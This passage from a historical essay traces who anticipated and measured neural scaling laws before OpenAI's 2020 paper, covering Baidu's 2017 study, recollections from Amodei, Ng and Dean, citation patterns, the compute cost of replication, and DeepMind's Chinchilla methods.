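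### Two public statements, in 2018 and 2019

In May 2018, a month before GPT-1 came out, OpenAI's *AI and compute* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Its main chart shows a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. AlexNet used about 0.006 petaflop/s-days, so AlphaGo Zero used roughly 1,700, nearly half of what GPT-3 would use.

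OpenAI wrote in the post that, within many domains, more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". This sounds like the 2020 finding, but the chart plots compute against date, not performance, and the post gives no formula for predicting performance from compute. OpenAI added that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of an algorithm. It also listed important results that had needed very little compute, among them the original Transformer, which took about a third as much as Baidu's Deep Speech 2.

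The post did give a worked method for counting training operations, the same one behind the 2020 paper's figure of six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI had therefore publicly explained how to calculate the values on the horizontal axis of its compute law 20 months before the paper appeared.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), wrote the best-known statement of the belief, a March 2019 essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He reviewed seventy years of research on chess, Go, speech and vision, and argued that in each case researchers had tried to build in human knowledge, but general methods that used growing computing power had worked better in the long run. He named search and learning as the methods that keep improving with more computation.

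Sutton argued from history, fitted no curve, and made no case for language models in particular. His later opinions show how much these beliefs can differ. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he now thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and has co-founded a laboratory to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. A researcher who agreed with "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019 might have spent a large budget on game-playing agents without ever plotting a Transformer's loss.

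### What Baidu's researchers remember

Greg Diamos, who wrote Baidu's 2017 study with eight others, described its origins in a 2024 interview. Around 2014 and 2015, his colleague Jesse Engel, a materials scientist by training, was training Baidu's speech recognition system many times with different settings. One set of runs produced a plot showing that accuracy rose with the amount of data and the size of the network, along a curve simple enough to write down as an equation. Diamos later took over a group of about forty researchers and decided that this was the most interesting thing he had seen. The group spent about a year looking for cases where the relationship failed, testing it on images, other speech models and language models, and found none.

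Much of this fits the published record. The Deep Speech 2 paper of December 2015 already reported a power law in the amount of speech data, and a year of attempts to break it would explain why the 2017 study covered so many tasks. Some of the details don't fit. Diamos thinks the paper came out in 2016, a year too early. He also remembers learning from theorists why the curve has its shape, whereas in the paper he and his co-authors said that existing theory did not explain their exponents. (He may have heard the explanation later.)

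Andrew Ng, who started Google Brain and later led the Baidu laboratory, has misremembered something more important. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Ng (2024) writes that his team at Baidu showed that performance improves along a straight log-log line "as you scale up a model", and calls this a precursor of OpenAI's laws. But the straight line in the 2017 study related error to the amount of data, not to model size. Someone who has since read the 2020 paper can easily remember the older work in its terms, and a reader who relied on Ng's letter would wrongly credit Baidu with the part of the finding about model size.

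Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, joined the same laboratory in late 2014, and he remembers something vaguer than Diamos does. He told Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that he had tried bigger networks, more data and longer training, and that the speech models kept getting better. "I didn't measure things precisely in those days," he said, but he and his colleagues had an informal sense that it worked. To Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he described it as beginner's luck. He was new to the field, his job was to make the best speech recognizer he could, and he had plenty of GPUs and data to try things with. He thought a young academic would have had to come up with something clever and new instead.

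He is probably too modest about the power law in data, since his name comes first on the Deep Speech 2 paper. For model size and training time, there may have been nothing more than his informal sense, because Engel's plot is known only from Diamos's description.

Diamos also says that Amodei understood what the curve implied and brought the idea to GPT-2. This is partly right at best. Amodei spent about a year at Google Brain after Baidu and was at OpenAI well before the 2017 study came out, so he could have taken only the early results with him. Amodei says he first thought the pattern was a quirk of speech recognition. Meeting Sutskever shortly before OpenAI started changed his mind, when Sutskever told him that "the models, they just want to learn".

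### The "Big Blob of Compute" and its date

At OpenAI, Amodei wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, in February 2026. Its claim was that clever techniques matter much less than people think and that only a few things matter much. He thinks he listed seven:

- the amount of raw compute
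- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data and how broad it is
- how long training lasts
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or reaching a goal
- two items about normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable so that training doesn't break down

Compute, data and length of training all became variables in the 2020 study. Model size is missing from the list as Amodei recalls it, though it may be implied, since compute and the amount of training together determine how large a model can be. The list includes only the factors that matter, without exponents, a joint formula or an allocation rule. Amodei adds that the document was not specifically about language models. OpenAI was also working on robotics and games at the time.

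His account of when he wrote the document is inconsistent. He dates the hypothesis to 2017 and says that Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson" a couple of years later, which fits that date. But he also says that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, only nine months before Sutton's essay. He again places GPT-1 in 2017 in his interview with Fridman. He may be thinking of early results that he saw inside OpenAI before the release, or his memory may be a year off. The discrepancy matters little for the counterfactual, because even June 2018 is a year and a half before the scaling paper.

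Amodei's accounts of when he became convinced vary more. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), an investor asks what made him so confident in scaling, and he names GPT-2.

| Interview | What he names | When |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, 2023 | A view formed gradually, which GPT-1 "solidified" | 2014 to 2017; GPT-1 came out in June 2018 |
| Amodei and Midha, September 2023 | GPT-2, which could translate (badly) from a few examples | 2019 |
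| Fridman, November 2024 | The first results from GPT-1 | 2017, by his dating |
| Patel, February 2026 | The same hypothesis since 2017, but even odds when he "first saw the scaling" | 2019 |

These can be reconciled if he was becoming convinced of different things. At Baidu he saw that larger speech models work better. He concluded from GPT-1 that a language model could be adapted to many other tasks with a little further training, so good next-word prediction was, as he put it, halfway to everywhere. He learned from GPT-2 that a larger model trained on broader text could do a task without being retrained for it. But he says that in 2019 he would have given even odds that all this would lead to AI at the level of human experts.

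He was at 50% in 2019, so he had not been certain of the same thing in 2017. OpenAI says its researchers had finished the scaling study before September 2019, so he may have "first seen the scaling" when he first saw the fitted curves.

He co-wrote the 2020 paper, but he still had questions after seeing the curves. He told Patel in 2023 that after seeing GPT-3 in 2020, he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than continuing to enlarge the model.

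### Google and DeepMind

Google had believers in scaling several years before OpenAI was founded. Andrew Ng recalls that around 2008 the neural network researcher Yoshua Bengio advised him to invent algorithms rather than bet on scaling. Ng trusted a diagram that Adam Coates and Honglak Lee had made in his group at Stanford, which showed that every kind of model they plotted became more accurate as it learned more features. He presented the diagram in 2010 and says it was the main reason he started Google Brain with scaling as its first goal.

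The diagram is stronger evidence than the memory, because it shows performance measured against a form of model size a decade before OpenAI's paper. But the models were small image classifiers, and Ng reports only that larger ones did better, so nobody could have used the diagram to predict how well a model a thousand times larger would do.

Dean, who was on the team, gives a matching account in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*. He says that when he began working on neural networks at Google in late 2011, he felt that the team should simply make the networks bigger by spreading the work over many machines. An early test used 16,000 processor cores and ten million frames from YouTube videos. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer — 25 years at Google*, he told Patel that the network was about 50 times larger than any before it and helped the team achieve a 60% relative improvement on the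 best result for sorting images into 20,000 categories. He took this as a sign that they should keep going.

Dean had already believed in scale in 1990, when he trained neural networks on 32 processors for his undergraduate thesis. He expected that many to be enough for really impressive results, but he says the field needed about a million times more compute. He was right that more compute would help, but he had no curve to extrapolate and so could not have known how much was needed.

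In the same interview, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, says he never thought n-gram models would become intelligent, although he and Dean worked with language models at Google in the 2000s. When neural language models arrived, he thought next-word prediction was "the best problem in the world". It was simple to state, the web supplied almost endless training data, and a system that did it really well could, in his view, do almost anything. This is nearly the whole case for GPT-3, apart from the scaling-law formula. He doesn't say when he came to think so, which makes his account hard to use as evidence about 2019.

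Outsiders have claimed that Google and DeepMind did not believe in scaling. Dean's remarks about how Google divided its resources are weak evidence of what anyone there thought in 2019, because they concern a later period. His interviewers suggested that OpenAI had been willing to stake everything on one project while Google gave each researcher a quota of compute, and Dean somewhat agreed. He said he had written a one-page memo calling it stupid to divide people and computers among separate efforts at Google Brain, the rest of Google Research and DeepMind. The DeepMind projects he mentions include Chinchilla, which dates from 2022, so the memo is good evidence that Google was poorly organized for very large models after GPT-3.

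One of the few contemporary descriptions of DeepMind before 2020 comes from a competitor. In his July 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 GPUs for exploratory work and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its Go program. If his numbers were about right, DeepMind was willing to give a single project a hundred times a researcher's normal allowance when it believed in the goal. But that goal was to play a game, and a laboratory can use large amounts of compute for years without studying how a language model's loss falls with scale.

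### Hindsight and the people who get interviewed

Nearly everyone quoted here about the past bet on large networks and won. Amodei, Dean and Shazeer give interviews because they lead or have led some of the most successful AI projects. Their interviewers tend to ask questions that assume they foresaw the success of scaling, which makes it harder for them to say they weren't very confident. Patel began his 2023 interview with Amodei by calling him one of the very few people who had seen scaling coming for years. In *Improving AI*, Midha asked Amodei why he had been so confident when everybody else thought it was crazy talk.

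Suppose that in 2015 a thousand researchers each bet on one of ten ideas at random, and one idea turned out to be right. Ten years later, journalists interview the roughly one hundred who chose it, but not the nine hundred who were just as convinced of something else. Everyone interviewed can truthfully say that they believed in the idea early, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the best people saw it coming.

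Real researchers don't choose at random, and Amodei says that he checked his idea on speech, Dota and robotics before trusting it. But the same selection also affects what one person remembers. Sutskever's 2017 emails include bets on robots and on competing agents alongside the bet on compute. If he described 2017 from memory in an interview today, he would probably recall the bet on compute more readily than the other two.

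For this reason, it seems sensible to give extra weight to remarks that don't flatter the speaker. Amodei's admissions that he did not measure precisely and gave only even odds in 2019 deserve more weight than his statement that he has held the same hypothesis since 2017. Dean's remark about his million-fold error deserves extra weight too.

Agreement among these witnesses is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had not known one another. Ng started Google Brain and then led the Baidu laboratory where Diamos and Amodei worked. Amodei went on to Google Brain and then to OpenAI. Sutskever had been a postdoctoral researcher with Ng before he worked at Google, and he persuaded Amodei to share the belief. To a fair extent, the same few people carried the belief between the three companies, so it did not arise separately at each.

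That makes it harder to say how widely others shared this view. Amodei told Fridman that a few people came to similar views at around the same time, naming Sutskever, Sutton and Gwern as examples. Gwern is a doubtful example, because he wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020 that GPT-3's continued gains from size had come "to the surprise of most (including myself)". His remark was written at the time and isn't self-serving, so it is good evidence that even sympathetic observers had expected diminishing returns.

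### A common hunch and a rare measurement

By 2015 it was common to believe that a larger network with more labeled data does better, and by 2018 this was taught in classes. Far fewer people expected the same of language models trained on plain text, or thought that scaling them would lead to general ability. Amodei and some of his colleagues at OpenAI did by 2018 or 2019, with varying confidence, and Shazeer at Google probably did too. In the interview covered by *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, Sutskever calls the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and says the age of scaling began in 2020, which suggests that the belief was not widely shared in the laboratories before then.

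Fitted laws were rarer still. Of the researchers interviewed, only those from Baidu describe an equation from before 2019, and Baidu published it. None of the Google researchers mentions an exponent, a joint formula or a rule for dividing a compute budget. Interviewers often ask who saw scaling coming, so anyone who had such results would naturally bring them up. This is weak evidence, since there are only a handful of interviews and a curve in somebody's old notebook may never have come up. But it counts against the idea that several companies already had the 2020 results and OpenAI was merely the first to publish them.

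A hunch would still have shortened the wait for the scaling laws somewhat, because people who expect large models to work are more likely to build them, and anyone who trains several sizes of one model has most of the data for a scaling plot. But they might not have drawn the plot. Ng and Dean had believed in scale at Google since 2011, with more hardware than anyone else, and in eight years neither they nor their colleagues published a law relating a language model's loss to its size.

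## How the field received the earlier results

Baidu published its fitted curves on 1 December 2017, so the power law in data was in print more than two years before OpenAI's paper. Several people, including some at OpenAI, read Baidu's paper closely.

### Reviews and talks, 2018 and 2019

In March 2018 Adrian Colyer, whose blog *The Morning Paper* summarized computer science research, reviewed the study by Hestness and colleagues. He called it a "really wonderful study with far-reaching implications" and thought it could affect some companies' strategies. He had found the study through the investor Nathan Benaich's AI newsletter. In May the data science website KDnuggets republished his review.

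Colyer mostly took the paper to be about data. He linked it to a well-known Google essay from 2009, "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", and wrote that the new results quantified the advantage of having more data. He advised companies to find a good model on a small dataset and then scale it up, much as a start-up looks for customers before it expands. He treated model size as a consequence of the amount of data, and did not suggest training a far larger language model. He first wrote that more data puts a team on an exponential path of improvement, but corrected the sentence after a reader objected that a power law gives diminishing returns.

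Few universities could have repeated the whole study, which took about 50 years of GPU time, just to check a result. But a partial check took little compute, as Komatsuzaki showed in 2019 with a single GPU.

The Baidu team also promoted the work. Hestness (2018) presented it to an industry audience in San Francisco that September, in *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*. The next year, at a conference run by Nvidia, Diamos (2019) explained why deep learning scales predictably with larger datasets and faster computers, in *Reaching Beyond Human Accuracy with AI Datacenters*. Both talks were for people who buy or build computing systems. The team published its 2019 forecast of a 24-billion-parameter language model at a symposium on parallel programming, where few language researchers would have looked for it.

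OpenAI's researchers found Baidu's 2017 study anyway. The February 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2, then OpenAI's largest model, cites it as a thorough analysis of how performance changes with model capacity and dataset size. The GPT-2 team added that their own results, though noisier, suggested similar trends continue beyond a billion parameters. Two of the paper's six authors, Dario Amodei and Rewon Child, had worked at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory. OpenAI published its scaling laws eleven months after the GPT-2 paper.

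### What citation counts can show

Citation counts suggest that OpenAI's paper received far more attention than Rosenfeld and colleagues' *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2020), which contained the first published joint formula. The scholarly index AMiner lists 122 citations of the earlier paper, while OpenAI's has thousands. Peer review doesn't explain the difference, because the earlier paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and OpenAI's remained a preprint.

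But a paper's total citation count includes citations from after OpenAI's paper came out in January 2020. Only citations from before then can show how much attention an earlier paper attracted without OpenAI's help. At that point, Baidu's study had been out for almost 26 months and Rosenfeld and colleagues' for less than four. The two 2019 papers that came closest to OpenAI's findings, Komatsuzaki's and Rosenfeld and colleagues', both cite the Baidu study, so the few people working on this exact question knew about it.

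After January 2020, the citation counts of the two earlier papers were also affected by OpenAI's paper. It raised them because anyone who followed up its references would find both papers. But some researchers cited only OpenAI for a power law that Baidu had also reported, which lowered the counts. The totals don't show which effect was larger.

The growth of the field also distorts yearly citation counts. If the number of papers on language models doubles every year and the same share of them cites the Baidu study, the study's yearly citations will be 16 times higher after four years, even though the average researcher is no more interested in it.

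A finding can also become too familiar to cite. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Andrew Ng remarks that using GPUs for AI is now so widely accepted that nobody bothers to cite the early papers that argued for it. A company that uses a scaling curve to plan its next purchase of computers also produces no citation. Epoch AI writes that research on how deep learning scales had only recently become widely known and part of practice.

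### How OpenAI described its forerunners

Kaplan and colleagues discuss earlier work in a short section near the end of their paper. They credit Banko and Brill, and also Goodman, with early power laws between performance and dataset size. They cite Baidu's 2017 and 2019 papers, which studied how model size scales with data size, and call that work perhaps the closest to their own. This credit is generous, but the section omits Baidu's most relevant result. Baidu had already measured a power law in data for the loss of neural language models.

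The same section cites one preprint by Rosenfeld and colleagues twice, under two different labels. OpenAI's researchers describe it in the main text as "very recent work" with a formula similar to theirs, and in a footnote as a paper that appeared after they had completed their own work. Somebody probably entered the preprint twice while revising the passage.

The footnote helps to date OpenAI's result. Rosenfeld and colleagues posted their first version on 27 September 2019, 118 days before OpenAI published. If "appeared" refers to that version, OpenAI had finished by late September. If it refers to the revised version of 20 December, or to the day somebody at OpenAI first saw the paper, the work may have ended later. "Completed" must refer to the experiments rather than the manuscript, because Kaplan and colleagues cite a Google paper that came out in October.

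The paper's dataset, WebText2, includes links that people posted on Reddit up to October 2018, so the runs in the paper can't have begun before then, although OpenAI may have done smaller tests on other text earlier. The measurements therefore probably date from the roughly eleven months between late October 2018 and late September 2019.

If the footnote is accurate, the paper was in fact withheld for almost four months. Nobody published a compute law for language models in that time, but four months is a short test.

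### Where the Baidu authors went

Hestness and colleagues all gave Baidu addresses in 2017. At least six of the nine later appeared on papers from other companies:

- Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou are among the authors of T5, a language model that Google described in October 2019.
- Mostofa Patwary is an author of Nvidia's paper on Megatron-LM, from September 2019, which describes a language model with 8.3 billion parameters.
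- Heewoo Jun is an author of Jukebox, OpenAI's music generator of April 2020, and of the October 2020 paper that extended OpenAI's scaling laws to images, video and mathematics.
- Newsha Ardalani led a 2022 study at Meta on scaling laws for recommendation systems.
- Joel Hestness is an author of the 2023 paper on Cerebras-GPT, a series of language models from the chip company Cerebras.

Greg Diamos later co-founded the benchmarking organization MLCommons and the AI company Lamini, according to Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024).

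Others had left the laboratory earlier. *End-to-End Speech Recognition in English and Mandarin* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2016) listed 34 authors from Baidu. Three of them (Bryan Catanzaro, Jared Casper and Patrick LeGresley) wrote the Megatron-LM paper with Patwary and two others, so four of its six authors had co-written one of these two Baidu papers. Erich Elsen, another of the 34, co-wrote DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study.

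By the end of 2019, people who had worked at the Baidu laboratory were at OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. They could have passed on things that the paper left out, such as which settings caused trouble on large datasets or how much effort each point on a curve took. Amodei probably brought the hunch to OpenAI this way. Child had a closer connection to the study, because he and Hestness both worked on a 2017 Baidu paper about spotting keywords in speech. OpenAI's January 2020 paper does not name Jun as an author or in its acknowledgements, so he may have had no part in it.

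Google and Nvidia did not publish fitted scaling laws soon after hiring researchers from the Baidu study, which suggests that know-how about scaling laws did not travel mainly with people. The T5 team cited the Baidu study and compared several ways of using four times as much compute, and the Megatron-LM team showed that larger models reached a lower loss, but neither team fitted a curve. Both companies did build very large models. The former Baidu researchers may have brought a willingness to build them, but it is just as possible that Google and Nvidia already wanted large models and hired people who could make them.

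The paper probably spread the fitted law itself quickly enough. OpenAI cited it within fifteen months, and anyone could have read it the day it came out.

### The argument over who was first

The question of priority came up again in late 2024, after Amodei said on a podcast that he had seen speech models improve with scale at Baidu in 2014. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* reported that people in AI circles began to debate whether Baidu had worked out the basis for large models before OpenAI, and that some saw Baidu's work as a sign that China had started earlier than most people assume.

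Diamos's speaker biography, MWC Barcelona's *Greg Diamos*, makes a stronger version of the claim. It credits him with discovering scaling laws at Baidu, writing the first paper two years before OpenAI, and motivating large language models. The two-year gap between publications is right, but "first paper" is too strong even for the power law in data, which Bell Labs had used in 1993. Baidu's study had a law for how the best model size grows with the data, but none for how loss falls with model size or compute. The GPT-2 paper shows that OpenAI's researchers had read the study, but not that they trained larger models because of it.

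Chinese media still tell a version of this story. 虎嗅网's profile of Amodei, *百度最狠前员工* (roughly, "Baidu's fiercest former employee", 2026), came out the day after Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. It traces the intuition behind the scaling laws to his time at Baidu and says he named the pattern later, at OpenAI. That intuition was not yet a fitted law. The profile may be right that the name mattered, because OpenAI put "scaling laws" in its title, while Baidu's title described scaling only as "predictable".

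It makes more sense to ask why a published result did so little to change what Baidu and its competitors built than to treat the question as a contest between countries. Baidu is a Chinese company, but its laboratory was in Sunnyvale, California, and several of its researchers later worked for American companies.

### Why the study changed so little at first

None of the networks Baidu trained for its study became a product or a famous demonstration. OpenAI announced GPT-3 four months after its scaling paper, which gave people a reason to go back and read the paper. Tan and Le also paired a scaling rule with a striking model in 2019, when they published EfficientNet, a record-breaking image classifier that anyone could download. Their paper has tens of thousands of citations, most of them presumably from people who used the network and had little interest in the rule. The lack of a striking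 model seems the most convincing explanation for why Baidu's results were less famous than OpenAI's, but it explains less about how experts reacted, since they could judge a curve without a demonstration.

The small exponents may have put some of those experts off. In its announcement, which ETF Trends republished, Baidu emphasized that "real models actually learn real-world data more slowly than suggested by theory." With Baidu's exponents, halving the error of an image classifier or a speech recognizer takes about ten times the data. Halving the loss of a word model, whose exponent was 0.066, takes about 36,000 times the data. Baidu's largest training set for word models had about 300 million words, so halving the loss from there would take around 11 trillion words, almost 700 times the text that OpenAI used in 2020. A manager who compared these data requirements in 2018 would sensibly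 have funded speech recognition over language models.

That comparison is misleading, because halving a loss in nats is a much bigger change than halving an error rate. A fall from 3.4 to 1.7 nats typically makes the model more than five times as likely to predict the right word. Text also needs no labels, so 11 trillion words is less absurd than 11 trillion labeled pictures. But in 2017 nobody knew what a language model could do at a lower loss.

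OpenAI's exponents were about as small as Baidu's, and OpenAI went ahead anyway. So small exponents can't have been enough to stop a laboratory that expected a lower loss to bring useful abilities. OpenAI had some evidence for that expectation from GPT-2 by early 2019, while Baidu had nothing comparable when it published.

Baidu also had other priorities. Diamos recalls in Connected Social Media's *Greg Diamos AI ML software pioneer* that one of the laboratory's projects was to improve Baidu's voice search with deep learning. The company's structure may have mattered as well. *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* (成, 2026), a history of Amodei's year at Baidu, reports that a reorganization in 2014 moved the language-processing team into the search business. The California laboratory then competed with Baidu's search engineers on speech recognition. The engineers narrowly won an internal test, but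 Ng took over their speech team anyway. The people who later measured the curves for language therefore worked in a laboratory known for its work on speech. Ng, their most senior advocate of scale, left Baidu in March 2017.

This is a reasonable explanation for why Baidu didn't act, but not for why Google, which had plenty of text and computers, didn't either. The choice of networks may have mattered more outside Baidu. The study came out six months after the Transformer and tested only recurrent networks for language, so by 2019 a reader could have dismissed its language curves as applying only to an outdated design.

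Baidu was slow to apply its own result to language. It announced a language model with 260 billion parameters in December 2021, four years after publishing the curves and nineteen months after GPT-3.

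## What other laboratories built and measured, 2018 to 2022

Baidu had scaling curves long before it had a large language model, but most other laboratories built large models first. From 2018 to early 2020, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft trained ever larger language models, often in several sizes, but published no law for how the loss falls with scale. These models show which laboratories had enough computing power to repeat OpenAI's study. The results in some of their published tables roughly follow a scaling law, but nobody seems to have fitted one to them.

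### The large models in order

GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in June 2018, and Google's BERT had 340 million that October. The largest models of the next three years included these:

| Model | Laboratory | Announced | Parameters | Main reason for its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | To see whether a larger model could do tasks it had not trained for |
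| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | To demonstrate software that splits one model across many GPUs |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | To push the best recipe from a large comparison of methods as far as possible |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | To make a chatbot's replies more sensible by lowering its loss |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | To need fewer examples for each new task, and to demonstrate training software |
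| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | To test learning from examples in the prompt, with the scaling laws as a guide |
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 600 billion | To translate 100 languages into English with one model |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 billion | To build a large Chinese model on Huawei's own chips and software |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | To compete with GPT-3 as a commercial service |
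| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | To train the largest model of its kind |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | To compare six sizes of model on a wide range of tasks |

GShard's 600 billion parameters are not comparable with the others, because each token passes through only a small fraction of them.

GPT-2, Megatron-LM and T5 came out before OpenAI's scaling paper, and Meena and Turing-NLG are very unlikely to have depended on it. Google posted the Meena paper four days after OpenAI's, and Microsoft announced Turing-NLG about three weeks after OpenAI's, at the end of a training run that must have taken weeks. So the size of the largest language model grew elevenfold in the year to February 2020 without help from the scaling paper.

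Nvidia's and Google's 2019 models also came in several sizes. Nvidia trained three sizes of Megatron-LM and reported each one's perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is its natural logarithm:

| Parameters | Perplexity | Loss, nats per word |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 19.3 | 2.96 |
| 2.5 billion | 12.8 | 2.55 |
| 8.3 billion | 10.8 | 2.38 |

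A straight line through the first and last of Nvidia's points on logarithmic axes has an exponent of 0.07, close to OpenAI's 0.076 for model size. The four sizes of GPT-2, tested on the same articles, give about 0.09. Three or four points are too few to show that the curve is a power law, and the slope in Nvidia's results gets shallower towards the end. Still, by September 2019 anyone could have estimated how fast loss falls with model size from these two public tables.

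After January 2020 the scaling laws became a reason for building large models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's allocation rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and of several later models, including Jurassic-1. DeepMind's Gopher paper also cites the 2020 law. Many laboratories also copied the length of GPT-3's training run, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model. GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG range from 175 to 530 billion parameters, but all four were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

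### The cost of repeating the 2020 study

OpenAI did not publish how much compute its study used, but the paper gives enough detail for an estimate. A standard run in Kaplan and colleagues' study took 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens, or 131 billion tokens in all, which is almost six passes over the dataset. For the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the cost is

6 × 1.5 × 10^9 × 1.31 × 10^11 ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 operations

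or about 14 petaflop/s-days. The smaller models add surprisingly little. If each model is half the size of the next one up and trains on the same number of tokens, the whole series costs 14 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), or 28 petaflop/s-days.

But the study included more than one series. To test whether shape matters, the team trained networks of 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters with 6, 48 and 207 layers. To fit the data law, they trained a network of about 700 million parameters on many subsets of the text. The joint formula needed networks of several sizes on each subset, although most of those runs stopped early. Including all these runs, and others that failed or never reached the paper, the study probably used between 100 and 300 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 3% to 8% of what GPT-3 used.

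In 2019 Nvidia's V100 chip performed about 40 trillion useful operations a second when training a Transformer. At that speed, 25 chips would take one day to complete a petaflop/s-day of computation, at a cost of about $1,800 at cloud list prices. The largest run would have cost about $25,000, and the whole study between $200,000 and $500,000.

Several laboratories had already spent that much compute, or close to it, on a single model:

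| Training run | Year | Approximate petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind | 2017 | 1,700 |
| Megatron-LM, Nvidia | 2019 | 90 |
| T5, Google | 2019 | 380 |
| Meena, Google | 2020 | more than 1,000 |
| Turing-NLG, Microsoft | 2020 | 190 |

Nvidia sustained 15 petaflop/s on the 512 GPUs that trained Megatron-LM. The whole OpenAI study would have taken one to three weeks on that cluster. Facebook could have run it too, since its RoBERTa language model of July 2019 took about 50 petaflop/s-days. The same is true of Baidu, whose 2017 study used 50 years of GPU time, or about 18,000 days. The OpenAI study would have taken at most 7,500 days on a single V100, though many of Baidu's GPUs were probably slower. A lack of money or hardware therefore doesn't explain why none of these companies published the laws first.

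On a typical university laboratory machine with eight V100s, the largest run alone would have taken six weeks, and the whole study between ten months and two and a half years. A university could have done a smaller version. Porian and colleagues measured the allocation rule with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and each measurement with a fixed learning-rate schedule took 1.54 × 10^20 operations, or 1.8 petaflop/s-days. An eight-GPU machine could have done that in under a week. This is a minimum, because they knew from earlier work which settings to try and which range to cover, and their tuning took slightly more than another 1.54 × 10^20 operations. They also measured only the allocation rule, and measuring the law in model size requires training large models for much longer.

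### A partial rediscovery at Berkeley

Anyone who measured scaling after OpenAI's paper appeared on 23 January 2020 could have read it, so the later a study came out, the weaker its agreement with that paper is as evidence of independent discovery. The best case for independence is *Train Large, Then Compress*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, that appeared about five weeks after OpenAI's. Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) call OpenAI's study "concurrent work", and five weeks would have been very little time to plan, run and write up their experiments.

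They asked which model size gives the best result from a fixed amount of hardware and time, which is nearly the same question OpenAI addressed with its allocation rule. They trained versions of RoBERTa with 3 to 24 layers and widths of 256 to 1,536 on 3.4 billion words from Wikipedia and books. RoBERTa learns to fill in hidden words in a text, whereas GPT models predict the next word. They also trained translation models on 36 million pairs of English and French sentences. They measured progress against both operations and hours on a real machine, because a GPU does many operations in parallel and a larger model can use it more fully.

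The Berkeley group found that larger models reached a given error in fewer steps, as Baidu's researchers had found in 2018 for recurrent networks, and that this saving usually outweighed the extra time per step. The best strategy was therefore to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving. The group also found that RoBERTa's total number of parameters mattered much more than the network's shape. OpenAI's 2020 paper reported the same findings about stopping early and about shape.

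The advantage of size had limits. The largest translation model learned more slowly per hour than the next largest. When the group cut RoBERTa's training text to 5% of the original, the largest models trained no faster than the smaller ones, and at 1% they overfitted and did worse. Large models also need more memory and computation to run once trained, so the group tested ways to shrink them, storing each parameter with fewer digits or setting the smallest parameters to zero. Large models lost less accuracy than small ones when compressed, and a heavily compressed large model was more accurate than a lightly compressed small one that took up the same memory.

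Li and colleagues fitted no formula and reported no exponents, so their results could not be used to calculate how large a model to build with a hundred times the compute. But they had reached the most surprising practical conclusion in OpenAI's paper at about the same time, working at a university with modest equipment. They also mention that the T5 team had already found that training a model four times larger was a good use of four times the compute. By early 2020, at least three groups had evidence that extra compute should go largely into model size, but only OpenAI had expressed this as an equation.

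### DeepMind's three methods

OpenAI's equation overestimated how large a model should be for a given compute budget and underestimated how much text it should be trained on. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a study of over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They used three methods to estimate the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and training text.

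1. **Lower edge of the training curves.** They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. For each of 1,500 levels of compute, they looked up which run had the lowest loss at that point, and noted its size and how many tokens it had seen.
2. **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and spent each one on models of many sizes, giving smaller models more tokens. Models that are too small lack capacity and models that are too large see too little text, so a plot of loss against size forms a valley. The bottom of the valley is the best size for that budget.
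3. **One formula for all runs.** They fitted L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and E the irreducible error, and calculated the best split from it.

The best model size grew as C^0.50 in the first method, C^0.49 in the second and C^0.46 in the third, where C is compute. OpenAI's exponent was 0.73. With an exponent of 0.50, the best use of ten times the compute is a model 3.2 times larger trained on 3.2 times as many tokens.

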